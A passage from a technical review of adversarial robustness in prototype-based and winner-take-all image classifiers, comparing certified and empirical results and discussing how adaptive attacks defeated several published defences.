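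ARML, Wang and colleagues' own method, trains the matrix to increase ρ itself, using pairs of nearby training examples from the same class and from a different one. On MNIST, it was the most robust method at every perturbation budget they list and had the best clean accuracy. So a learned matrix doesn't have to make a classifier fragile. The fragility comes from choosing the matrix with a training objective that ignores how much the pixels have to change.

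Tangent LVQ also learns a matrix, but a constraint prevents the matrix from stretching differences. Its distance to a prototype is $\lVert (I - WW^{\mathsf T})(x - w) \rVert$, where the columns of $W$ are the learned directions. The matrix $I - WW^{\mathsf T}$ removes those directions and leaves the rest unchanged, so its singular values are all 0 or 1. In the two-pixel example, tangent LVQ could discard the second pixel, but a difference of 0.1 in the first would still count as 0.1, and the margin would be 0.05 with no division. On MNIST, each prototype discarded only 12 of 784 directions, so it could not base its decision on a few faint ones. With ten subspaces per class, tangent LVQ kept 77% accuracy under the attacks that reduced matrix LVQ to 3%.

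### An image distance from a neural network

No matrix can make two views of the same dog close and a dog and a cat far apart, so work on photographs needs a more flexible distance. A popular choice is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It compares two images by how a fixed neural network responds to them:

1. Run both images through the network, usually AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs.
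2. At several layers, take the list of activations at each position in the image and rescale it to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's lists from the other's, square the differences, average over positions and add up the layers.

The full version also weights the activations, with weights fitted to human judgements. People looked at a reference image and two distorted copies, and chose the copy that looked closer to the reference.

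Voráček and Hein used the unweighted version. If $\phi(x)$ is the long vector of all the rescaled activations, each divided by the square root of the number of positions in its layer, then the LPIPS distance is

$$d(x, y) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y) \rVert_2.$$

LPIPS is an ordinary ℓ2 distance between neural network activations instead of pixels. Prototypes can therefore be placed in activation space and trained there for large guaranteed radii, and all the ℓ2 theory still applies. A guaranteed radius of 0.5 then means that no image within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 of the input gets a different label. One drawback is that a prototype in this space may not correspond to any image, so it may be impossible to view as a picture.

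These guarantees are valid but too conservative, because they allow the attacker to reach any point in the space of activations, including points that no image produces. Excluding all such points is computationally intractable. However, LPIPS rescales the activations at each position to a fixed length, and AlexNet's activations are never negative. These constraints exclude many of the impossible points by confining the attacker to pieces of spheres.

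For example, take a single position with two activations. The image is at (1, 0), the correct prototype at (1, 0) and the incorrect one at (0.8, 0). The boundary is the line where the first activation equals 0.9, at a distance of 0.1 from the image. But the image's activations must have length 1, which rules out (0.9, 0). The closest point on the boundary with length 1 is (0.9, 0.436), so the true radius is 0.447. In general, restricting activations to spheres makes the problem non-convex, but its dual is convex and has a single variable, so a simple search finds a valid lower bound on the radius. Voráček and Hein report that the restriction greatly improved their guarantees.

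### Strong under LPIPS, weak in pixels

On CIFAR-10, Voráček and Hein's perceptual prototype classifier had a clean accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 49.2% for their prototypes on pixels. Its certified accuracy under LPIPS was 40.5%. They compared it with a ResNet-50 that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained on LPIPS-bounded attacks. An attack with an LPIPS budget of 0.5 reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.6% to 9.8%. The same type of attack left the prototype classifier with 70.3%, so its true robust accuracy is between 40.5% and 70.3%.

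They also attacked the classifier in pixel space. The table shows its accuracy under these attacks and, where reported, the accuracy proved for GLVQ with 128 pixel prototypes per class.

| Budget | Perceptual prototypes, under attack | GLVQ on pixels, proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ 1/255 | 49% | – |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 23% | 35.2% |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 2% | – |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0% | – |
| ℓ2 0.14 | 51% | 41.5% |
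| ℓ2 0.25 | 29% | 37.9% |
| ℓ2 0.5 | 5% | – |
| ℓ2 1 | 0% | – |

At 1/255 the perceptual classifier does about as well as Amini and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet-18. At 2/255 it does better than the ResNet-18 but worse than GLVQ.

The LPIPS and pixel results are consistent. About 40% of the test images have a proven LPIPS guarantee, but only 2% survive pixel changes of up to 4/255. So at least 38% of the test images have a valid guarantee even though a perturbation of at most 4/255 changes their label. Each of those perturbations must move the image farther in LPIPS than the guaranteed radius. AlexNet amplifies them, as Ω amplified the change to the first pixel in the example, so converting the guaranteed radius to pixels would mean dividing it by AlexNet's Lipschitz constant.

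### Is LPIPS the better threat model?

One can reasonably argue for judging the classifier by LPIPS and disregarding the pixel results. Pixel norms are a poor stand-in for "changes that don't alter what a person sees": shifting a striped image by one pixel barely changes how it looks but can produce a large pixel distance. LPIPS agrees better with human judgements of similarity, and it tracks the severity of common corruptions of photographs more closely than ℓ2 distance does. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, people begin to see differences above an LPIPS distance of about 0.5, so a guarantee up to that distance would cover a large share of the changes that matter.

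The trouble with this defence is that a change of 4/255 is very hard to see, so its size should be small under a distance that tracks human perception. If it is large under LPIPS, the guarantee leaves out the kind of change that made adversarial perturbations a concern, and an attacker has no reason to stay within an LPIPS budget.

Later tests of LPIPS itself support the objection. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) pointed out that people had used LPIPS to define threat models without knowing whether it was robust to imperceptible changes. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, searched for perturbations that make the LPIPS distance as large as possible while changing no pixel value by more than 0.05, or about 13/255. For nearly all the validation images in a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they found one that pushed the distance above 0.5, although the two images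 looked almost identical. (Their formula omits the final square root, so their 0.5 isn't quite the 0.5 of the CIFAR-10 comparison.)

They also attacked LPIPS on the task it was designed for, predicting which of two distorted images people find closer to a reference. On distortions produced by neural networks, its score fell from 83.5% to about 69% (guessing would score 50%) when the attacker could change pixel values by 8/255.

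R-LPIPS, which Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed as a replacement for LPIPS, is LPIPS with adversarially trained features. It assigned small distances to the perturbations that had fooled LPIPS. When they used R-LPIPS to set the attacker's budget, again at 0.5, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. A distance that gives smaller values to the same change allows larger changes within the same budget, so this drop doesn't show that the network is weaker against equally visible changes. But Ghazanfari and colleagues say the new perturbations are still invisible. If so, the ResNet-50, although trained against LPIPS attacks, was vulnerable to invisible changes that the LPIPS budget had excluded.

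LPIPS can also make the opposite error and treat visible differences as small. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) reports that images optimised for a low LPIPS distance show more artefacts than those optimised for its own measure. It also reports that LPIPS with AlexNet scores 68.6% on average at predicting human choices across six kinds of distortion. No measure could reach 100%, because people disagree with one another. *CLPIPS* (2026) notes that a single scale can't reflect how much weight a particular person gives to colour, composition or content.

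Newer perceptual distances have similar weaknesses. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tested DreamSim, a later distance built on larger networks, and found that versions based on a single network had a robust accuracy close to zero at perturbation sizes of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ2. Distances built on adversarially trained networks did much better. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) uses nine measures to assess how visible its perturbations are, because individual measures can disagree on adversarial images and an attacker can optimise against each.

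The comparison of 40.5% with 9.8% is also uneven, because the prototype classifier makes its decision with the same AlexNet activations that are used to measure the attacker's budget. To fool it, an attacker has to move those activations, which the budget limits. The ResNet-50 uses different features, which may change a lot while AlexNet's barely change. Any classifier looks robust if the budget is measured with its own distance. Saralajew and colleagues expect matrix LVQ, too, to be strongly robust against attacks measured by $\lVert \Omega\delta \rVert$. The LPIPS result is more informative than that would be, because AlexNet's features were fixed in advance and agree with human judgements on ordinary distortions, whereas Ω was trained to separate the classes.

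Laidlaw and colleagues found that training against LPIPS attacks also gave some robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. The prototype classifier is far more robust under LPIPS but fails against pixel-space attacks, so Voráček and Hein call it an open question whether robustness under LPIPS carries over to other threat models. A plausible explanation is that Laidlaw and colleagues trained the whole network on attacked images, which can make its features less sensitive to pixel changes. The prototype classifier takes its features from an ordinarily trained AlexNet, and moving the prototypes doesn't change how those features respond to a perturbed image.

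The pixel results should count for more when assessing security. The LPIPS guarantee is correct and covers some changes that pixel norms handle badly, but anyone who can edit pixels can get around it with a change that is hard to see.

A perceptual distance can still carry a guarantee in pixel space if the network that computes it never increases the distance between two images. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) builds such a distance on a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and provides certificates for all perturbations within an ℓ2 ball around an image. If prototypes were placed in the output space of such a network, their hypothesis margins would hold in pixel space without being divided by a Lipschitz constant. But the network also couldn't enlarge small differences between classes, so it would have to learn features in which the classes are already far apart.

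## Prototype layers on top of deep networks

Voráček and Hein's perceptual classifier relied on a network that other people had trained for a different task. It is more common to train the network for the task at hand. A deep network φ turns the input into an embedding, a list of perhaps 64 numbers, and the closest prototype in that space gives the label:

$$\text{label}(x) = c_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert \phi(x) - w_k \rVert.$$

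Saralajew and colleagues count LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from 1998, as the first deep network with a prototype layer on top, because its last layer compared the input with a stored model of each class.

Storing prototypes in a network's embedding space instead of pixel space saves memory and, more importantly, raises accuracy. One pixel prototype for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 150 million numbers, while ResNet-50, a standard network for the same images, has 26 million parameters. GLVQ classifies about 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly on pixels, while Khan and colleagues measured 79% on the embedding of a small network with three convolutional layers.

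The margin theorem still holds in the embedding, where it guarantees that the label stays the same as long as φ(x) moves less than a certain distance. The attacker, however, changes x. In matrix LVQ, where φ is linear, dividing that distance by the largest singular value of the matrix gives a corresponding guarantee for x. A comparable factor is hard to compute for a deep network, which may also stretch differences much more around some inputs than around others.

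Suppose the embedding is a single number, with the correct prototype at 0, the incorrect one at 1 and the input's embedding at 0.1. The boundary is at 0.5, so the margin is 0.4. If the network multiplies small changes around this input by 1,000, changing the input by 0.0004 is enough to reach the boundary. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because its loss depends on the embeddings of the training images and not on those of slightly altered copies.

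Margins in an embedding also have no natural unit. Multiplying the network's outputs and the prototypes by 10 makes every margin ten times as large, but doesn't change how any input is classified or how hard the classifier is to attack.

### Max-Mahalanobis centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, deliberately created large embedding margins. They started from a theoretical result that robust training needs more data than ordinary training. They couldn't add images, so they packed each class tightly in the embedding, hoping to put enough training examples in every neighbourhood.

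The usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, doesn't pack classes tightly. It depends only on the differences between the class scores, so training can keep lowering it by pushing embeddings farther and farther out. Pang and colleagues replaced it with the squared distance to a fixed centre for the correct class:

$$L_{\text{MMC}}(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \phi(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2.$$

The class centres, called Max-Mahalanobis centres, are fixed before training. They all have length 10 and are spread as far apart as possible. With ten classes, any two centres are 14.9 apart, so an image mapped exactly to its own class's centre has a hypothesis margin of half that distance, 7.45.

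They reported these results for a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The PGD attack used 50 steps and a budget of 8/255. The last column gives the average ℓ2 size of the perturbations that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD | Carlini-Wagner distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 92.9% | 3.6% | 0.07 |
| Random fixed centres | 92.3% | 18.4% | – |
| Max-Mahalanobis centres | 92.7% | 24.8% | 0.17 |
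| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 0.63 |
| Adversarial training, Max-Mahalanobis centres | 83.0% | 53.5% | 0.85 |

The new loss appeared to add considerable robustness with almost no drop in accuracy and little extra computation. Pang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Running PGD for 100 or 200 steps did not lower accuracy further. A black-box attack that estimates gradients from random probes left accuracy at 57% with 128 probes and 37% with 8,192, and never did better than the white-box attack.

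Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless reduced the accuracy to below 0.5%, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). They first looked at the class scores and found an unusual pattern, with the highest typically near 0 and the others near −200. Successful training should produce this pattern, because the scores are negative squared distances and the squared distance between two centres is 222. But softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The cross-entropy loss is then flat, so an attack that tries to increase it has no gradient to follow.

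Dividing the scores by a constant helped a little, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and attacked the distances directly. For each wrong class $i$, they ran PGD to minimise

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \mu_i \rVert^2,$$

which pulls the embedding towards the wrong centre. An image counted as broken if the attack worked for any of the nine wrong classes. The wide gaps between the centres gave practically no protection, because the network could carry almost any image across them in response to a change of 8/255 per colour value.

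The two papers disagree about what the original evaluation contained. Tramèr and colleagues write that it had no adaptive attacks and only maximised cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues describe attacks on the distances, including one that differs from Tramèr and colleagues' formula only by a factor of ½, which makes no difference to PGD. They report 26.6% accuracy under 50 steps of this attack. Trying all nine wrong classes instead of a single target probably explains part of the gap.

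Their untargeted attack had a worse problem, since it only pushed the embedding away from the correct centre. If the correct centre is at 0 and a wrong one is at 10, moving the embedding from 0 to −5 raises the loss but takes it farther from the boundary. I can't tell from the two papers what explains the rest of the difference. The conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a perturbation that changes the label is enough to show that the defence failed on that image.

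The starting accuracy of 24% matches the network without adversarial training, so the last row of the table may hold up better. One reason to doubt this is that accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 45.1% when Pang and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255. With cross-entropy and the same kind of adversarial training, it fell from 47.8% to 16.0%. Such a slow decline is more likely to come from an ineffective attack than from a network that withstands twice the perturbation almost as well.

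### Codewords as prototypes

Verma and Swami's 2019 ensemble also labels an input by the closest of several fixed points. Each class has a codeword, a string of zeros and ones. Separate networks each predict one bit, and the ensemble chooses the class whose codeword is closest to their predictions.

The scheme is based on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message after a few bits have flipped. If every two codewords differ in at least eight places, three wrong bits still leave the correct codeword closest. An attacker therefore has to fool at least four networks with one perturbation. Because each network learns to split the classes differently, Verma and Swami hoped that a perturbation that fooled one would not fool the others.

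They reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can get more than 10% right. They took the fall in accuracy as the budget grew as evidence that their gradients were not masked. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because accuracy should have fallen much further.

The cause was that the code computed the attack's loss in a numerically unstable way. It squeezed each network's output into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied softmax, and took another logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing and the first logarithm and used a different loss, which brought accuracy below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, started five times from random points, and accepted a success at any step of the attack, which brought accuracy below 5%.

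The margin between codewords was genuine, but it counted bits. Nothing limited how many bits a small change to the pixels could flip.

### Carrying the margin back to the input

If the amount by which the network can stretch differences between inputs is bounded, a margin in the embedding space guarantees that small enough pixel changes will not change the predicted class. Khalid and Paaßen stated this result in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* in April 2026, and Khan and colleagues reused it in a longer follow-up.

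Suppose the network $φ$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ around an input $x$, and the classifier on top of it gives the same label to every point within $ε$ of $φ(x)$. Then the combined model gives the same label to every input within $ε/L$ of $x$.

If $\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon/L$, then the embedding of $x'$ is at most $L \cdot \varepsilon/L = \varepsilon$ away from $φ(x)$, so the head gives $x'$ the same label as $x$.

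Khan and colleagues call the theorem "somewhat trivial". With a nearest-prototype head, it guarantees that the label will not change under any perturbation smaller than $m/L$, where $m$ is the hypothesis margin in the embedding. In the earlier example, this bound is 0.4/1,000 = 0.0004.

A small $L$ does not help by itself, because dividing the embedding by 10 divides both $L$ and $m$ by 10, leaving their ratio unchanged. Training has to keep the classes far apart relative to the distance that a small perturbation can move the embedding.

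Some networks, such as LipNeXt, have a bounded Lipschitz constant by construction. Khan and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss. For each training image $x_i$, they create a neighbour $y_i$ by adding random noise, and penalise the network if it stretches the distance between the two by more than a target factor $L$:

$$\lambda \sum_i \max\big\{0,\; \lVert \phi(x_i) - \phi(y_i) \rVert^2 - L^2 \lVert x_i - y_i \rVert^2 \big\}.$$

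This takes much less computation than adversarial training, which has to run an attack for every image. But random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. Suppose a network responds to only one direction in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images and passes on changes in that direction at full size. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but random noise typically has only about 1/55 of its length in any given direction, so the measured stretch would be around 0.018. More than nine in ten noisy neighbours would satisfy a target of 0.032, even though the true constant is over thirty times as large.

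Khan and colleagues therefore don't claim any certified accuracy. Their evidence for robustness comes from attacks.

### Three heads on two embeddings

In the April study, which used a target of $L = 1$ and tested only against FGSM, GLVQ with the penalty was consistently the most robust combination. In the follow-up, Khan and colleagues found that the penalty has almost no effect at targets above about 0.7, because ordinary training already keeps the measured stretch below that. They also disclose that in preliminary runs with $L = 1$ they had mistakenly included the penalty in the loss that the attack maximised. This weakened the attack and made the classifier look much more robust than it was. They don't say whether these runs were the ones behind the April paper, but the target is the same, so I would disregard the April comparison.

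For the follow-up they lowered the target to 0.032. To separate the effect of the head from that of the penalty, they trained one embedding with the penalty and one without, each jointly with an ordinary linear head. They then froze each embedding and fitted two more heads to it, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and GLVQ with one prototype per class. The prototypes were images that the network embedded like any other input. The table gives clean accuracies and the average ℓ2 perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on MNIST.

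| Embedding | Head | MNIST, clean | MNIST, distance | CIFAR-10, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Linear | 98.2% | 0.91 | 79.0% |
| Ordinary | SVM | 98.3% | 0.91 | 78.8% |
| Ordinary | GLVQ | 97.8% | 1.57 | 79.2% |
| With penalty | Linear | 98.4% | 1.79 | 76.3% |
| With penalty | SVM | 98.5% | 1.79 | 76.8% |
| With penalty | GLVQ | 98.1% | 2.93 | 76.5% |

On MNIST, the penalty nearly doubled the distance for every head. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, GLVQ with the penalty kept 52.9% accuracy, while all three heads on the ordinary embedding were close to zero. This is modest for MNIST, where GLVQ with ℓ∞ distances on raw pixels, without a deep network, has a *certified* accuracy of 80.8% at the larger budget of 0.3.

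The benefit largely disappeared on photographs. For GLVQ on CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner distance was 0.194 both with and without the penalty, although the penalised version was the most robust model under PGD. On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the penalty raised GLVQ's distance from 0.387 to 0.414. This increase is smaller than the measurement noise, since the distance for an ordinary linear head changed from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs. Under PGD on Imagenette, the SVM with the penalty was the most robust model over the range of attack strengths where accuracy was still substantial.

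The penalty didn't achieve its target on photographs either. At the end of training, 95% of the sampled pairs on CIFAR-10 violated the constraint, compared with 25% on MNIST. The average stretch on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, about two and a half times the target. Making the penalty ten times as heavy reduced the violations to 40%, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 67.0%. On Imagenette the same change cut clean accuracy from 66% to 31%.

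### Is it the prototypes?

Khan and colleagues conclude that the choice of head matters more than the penalty. GLVQ was more robust than the other two heads even on the ordinary embedding. They attribute this to the hypothesis margin built into a nearest-prototype rule, which a linear layer with softmax lacks. They suggest that some of this margin survived in the input because the small network happened not to stretch differences very much.

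I don't think this explanation works. The GLVQ head is linear in the embedding because it is a nearest-prototype classifier with one prototype per class. All three heads therefore compare ten weighted sums of the same embedding values.

A linear layer has a margin in the embedding too. If its class scores are $s_i = W_i \cdot \phi(x) + b_i$, the distance from φ(x) to the boundary between the correct class $y$ and a rival $j$ is

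$$\frac{s_y - s_j}{\lVert W_y - W_j \rVert}.$$

The theorem also applies to this margin. So if GLVQ is more robust on the same embedding, the reason must be either where its training puts the boundaries or that the attacks against it were weaker.

Better decision boundaries would give GLVQ a real advantage. It places each boundary halfway between the embeddings of two prototype images, which may leave a wider margin on both sides than cross-entropy does. But the SVM is also trained to maximize the margin, and it did no better than the linear head on MNIST. Khan and colleagues say they can't explain this difference and it needs more theoretical work.

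The attacks are a serious alternative explanation, because Khan and colleagues maximised cross-entropy against the linear head and the SVM, but the GLVQ cost against GLVQ. An attack can raise the GLVQ cost without moving the embedding closer to the boundary. For example, if the squared distances to the correct and incorrect prototypes are 1 and 20, then $\mu = -19/21 \approx -0.905$. Moving the embedding 10 units at right angles to the plane containing it and the two prototypes adds 100 to both squared distances. The cost rises sharply, to $-19/221 \approx -0.086$, but the embedding is exactly as far from the boundary as before.

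This distraction may have only a small effect, because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step and the distraction fades as the two distances become equal. An easy check would be to attack all three heads by raising $s_j - s_y$ for each wrong class in turn, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with the Max-Mahalanobis centres. Until someone does this, it's unclear how much of GLVQ's lead is real. The effect of the penalty on MNIST is better supported, because the comparison between embeddings uses the same attack loss for a given head.

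All the figures are also probably too high, because each attack had a single random start, PGD ran for only 20 steps on the colour images, and Khan and colleagues left AutoAttack for future work.

### Prototypes with adversarial training

A prototype head can also sit on an adversarially trained network. *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Adv-DPNP. Each class has one prototype, which is also the weight vector of the final layer. All the prototypes have the same length, so the one with the highest score is also the closest, and the head is again linear.

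The training loss combines four terms:

- cross-entropy, on both clean and attacked images;
- the squared distance from each embedding to its class's prototype, also on both;
- a term that pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival;
- a penalty for giving different probabilities to an image and its attacked copy.

Training uses attacked images to update the network, but only clean images to update the prototypes. The prototypes are meant to be stable points towards which the network can pull attacked images back.

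Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in this way and compared it with ResNet-18s trained by four other adversarial methods. TRADES also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, MART puts more weight on misclassified images, and AT-HE rescales all embeddings and weight vectors to a fixed length. Accuracy under attack was measured with AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255.

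| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

These numbers are much more trustworthy than those for the Max-Mahalanobis centres. Increasing PGD from 20 to 500 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.5%, and using 20 random starts instead of one lowered it by half a percentage point. Attacking the full training loss, including the distances to the prototypes, gave 53.4% instead of 53.7%. With large enough perturbation budgets, PGD succeeded on every image.

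However, Adv-DPNP's gain in robustness is tiny. It leads TRADES by 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, or 18 test images, and trails two of the older methods on CIFAR-100. Its clean accuracy improves more clearly, beating the best of the other methods by 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.78 on CIFAR-100. But even this improvement may have little to do with prototypes, since Adv-DPNP changes several parts of the training at once and no experiment isolates the prototypes' contribution.

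Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also measured the angles between the prototypes. On CIFAR-10, the two closest prototypes were 94.5° apart, compared with 64.9° for the closest weight vectors from standard adversarial training. The largest possible angle between the closest pair for ten classes is 96.4°, which is achieved by the arrangement that Pang and colleagues had fixed in advance. Although the classes were spread almost as widely as possible, robust accuracy was only one point higher. The spacing of the classes in the embedding therefore does not seem to have limited robustness, and nearly all of the robustness seems to have come from training the network on attacked images.

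### Part-prototype networks

Many deep prototype networks are designed mainly to explain their decisions. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compares patches of the embedded image with learned parts, such as a bird's beak or wing, and a linear layer adds up the similarities to score each class. A user can then see which parts of the training images the network matched to the input.

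The margin theorem doesn't cover these networks, even in the embedding, because the closest prototype may not determine the label. Saralajew and colleagues give the example of PIPNet, a related network, which mistook a fish crow for a common raven. The most similar prototype correctly indicated a crow, but a less similar one had a larger weight and determined the label.

Their own 2025 classifier, which adds up evidence from shared components, avoids such arbitrary weights. The deep version is 87.8% accurate on a standard set of bird photographs, compared with 84.3% for PIPNet with a similar network. The paper's title calls the network robust, but the certified figures and AutoAttack results come from the shallow version on MNIST. With a deep network in front, the proven radius applies only to the embedding and not to the input image, as with every other design here.

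ProtoPNet has no special resistance to attack. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020) tested it without any defence on photographs of 196 car models. Its accuracy was 84.5% on clean images and 0.00% under the strongest of the ℓ∞ attacks. The paper proposes pushing the prototypes of different classes apart, which reportedly matched adversarial training in some tests. Given the experience with Max-Mahalanobis centres, this defence should be tested against an attack aimed directly at the similarities before anyone relies on that claim.

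An attacker may also want to change the explanation. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann and colleagues used noise that people can't see to attack ProtoPNets trained on bird photographs. According to *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023), the similarity to the prototypes dropped drastically, and also dropped after ordinary image compression. Adversarial training and more varied training images made the similarities more stable but reduced accuracy somewhat.

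*Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) later measured this with a stability score, the share of test images in which a prototype still matches the same part of the object after a PGD attack. The problem also affects sound recordings. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) attacked the embeddings of an audio version of ProtoPNet, and adversarial training again made the prototypes more stable.

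*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) mentions the fast certification of nearest-prototype classifiers as a contribution to the debate about these weaknesses. But that method bases its certificates on distances between the input and the prototypes. Applying it to ProtoPNet would require a bound on how much the network amplifies differences between inputs, and a final layer that assigns the class of the closest prototype.

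## Winner-take-all units and the jumps they create

A nearest-prototype classifier makes one hard choice, at the end, while winner-take-all units make hard choices inside the network and pass the results to later layers.

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers, one per unit, and applies an activation function before passing the list on. The most common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and keeps the rest. k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) keeps the $k$ largest numbers in the layer and sets the others to zero:

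$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Local winner-take-all (LWTA) splits the layer into small groups and holds a separate contest in each:

$$\psi(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is the largest entry in its group,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) also describes a more restrictive binary form, in which the winner outputs 1 instead of its own value. The paper's own networks choose the winners at random. Max-pooling, a standard operation in image networks, also picks the largest number in each group, but it drops the other positions instead of filling them with zeros.

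The table applies all of these to the list (3, 2, −1, 0.5, 1). The groups are the first two numbers and the last three.

| Operation | Output |
| --- | --- |
| ReLU | (3, 2, 0, 0.5, 1) |
| Max-pooling | (3, 1) |
| LWTA | (3, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Binary LWTA | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) |
| k-WTA with k = 2 | (3, 2, 0, 0, 0) |

Winner-take-all units come from models of competing neurons. In 1982, Grossberg showed that a circuit of neurons that inhibit their neighbours can identify the largest of several numbers. Majani and colleagues extended this to the K largest in 1989, and Maass later proved that a single unit of this kind can compute any Boolean function. These early units output only zeros and ones. In 2013, Srivastava and colleagues used value-passing local winner-take-all (LWTA) units in deep networks, mainly to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a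 new one.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed k-WTA as a defence against adversarial perturbations. They replace every ReLU in a network with k-WTA and fix the share of winners, γ, usually at 0.1 or 0.2, so that $k$ grows with layer size. In a convolutional layer, all positions and channels compete together. If two units tie for the last place, the one listed first wins.

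### Why the smallest distance is continuous and the winner isn't

Nearest-prototype classifiers also pick a winner, but they have a provable margin because the margin depends only on the smallest distances, which don't jump when a different prototype becomes the closest. For example, if a small change to the input swaps two prototypes' distances of 1.00 and 0.99, the smallest distance is 0.99 both before and after.

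Given the same two numbers, a k-WTA layer with $k = 1$ outputs (1.00, 0) for (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1.00) for (0.99, 1.00). The input moves by 0.014 in the ℓ2 norm and the output by 1.41, a hundred times as far. With ReLU, the output would also move by 0.014. With max-pooling it would not move at all, because max-pooling outputs 1.00 both times and discards which unit supplied it.

Starting from (1.000, 0.999) makes the amplification a thousandfold, and narrowing the gap between the two values increases it without limit. k-WTA and LWTA layers therefore have no finite Lipschitz constant.

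(The label of a nearest-prototype classifier jumps at a boundary too, as any label must. But the margin proof works with the distances, and no layer comes after the label to amplify the jump.)

How much a switch matters depends on the next layer. Xiao and colleagues derive the size of the jump there. If unit $i$ drops out and unit $j$ takes its place, the next layer's values jump by

$$(W_j - W_i)\,x^*,$$

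where $W_i$ and $W_j$ are the weights that the next layer gives to the two units and $x^*$ is the value at which they tied. If the weights are the same, nothing happens. If they are +1 and −1, the swap in the example moves the next layer's value from +1 to −1.

The formula also explains why ReLU has no jumps, although it too switches units on and off. A ReLU unit switches at zero, so its contribution has already shrunk to zero when it switches off. A k-WTA unit switches at the layer's $k$-th largest value, which rises as the share of winners, γ, shrinks. If a layer's values follow a standard normal distribution, units switch at about 0.84 with γ = 0.2 and at about 1.28 with γ = 0.1.

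### How often the winners change

Hard selection is intuitively appealing as a defence because changes in the losing units never reach the next layer while the winner stays the same, so a small perturbation should mostly disappear. In binary LWTA it disappears completely. The case is weaker for k-WTA, because the winners' own values still pass through in full and ReLU already blocks changes in its negative units.

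The argument assumes that inputs usually lie far from a switch and that few units could switch. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent LWTA groups, and a given perturbation has a 1% chance of changing the winner in each. The chance that no winner changes is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten winners change, whether or not the groups are independent.

In k-WTA all the units compete in one contest, so the set of winners changes when a perturbation closes the gap between the weakest winner and the strongest loser. A convolutional layer with 64 channels at CIFAR-10's resolution has 65,536 values. If these were independent draws from a standard normal distribution and γ were 0.1, the average gap would be about 0.00009, which practically any perturbation is large enough to close.

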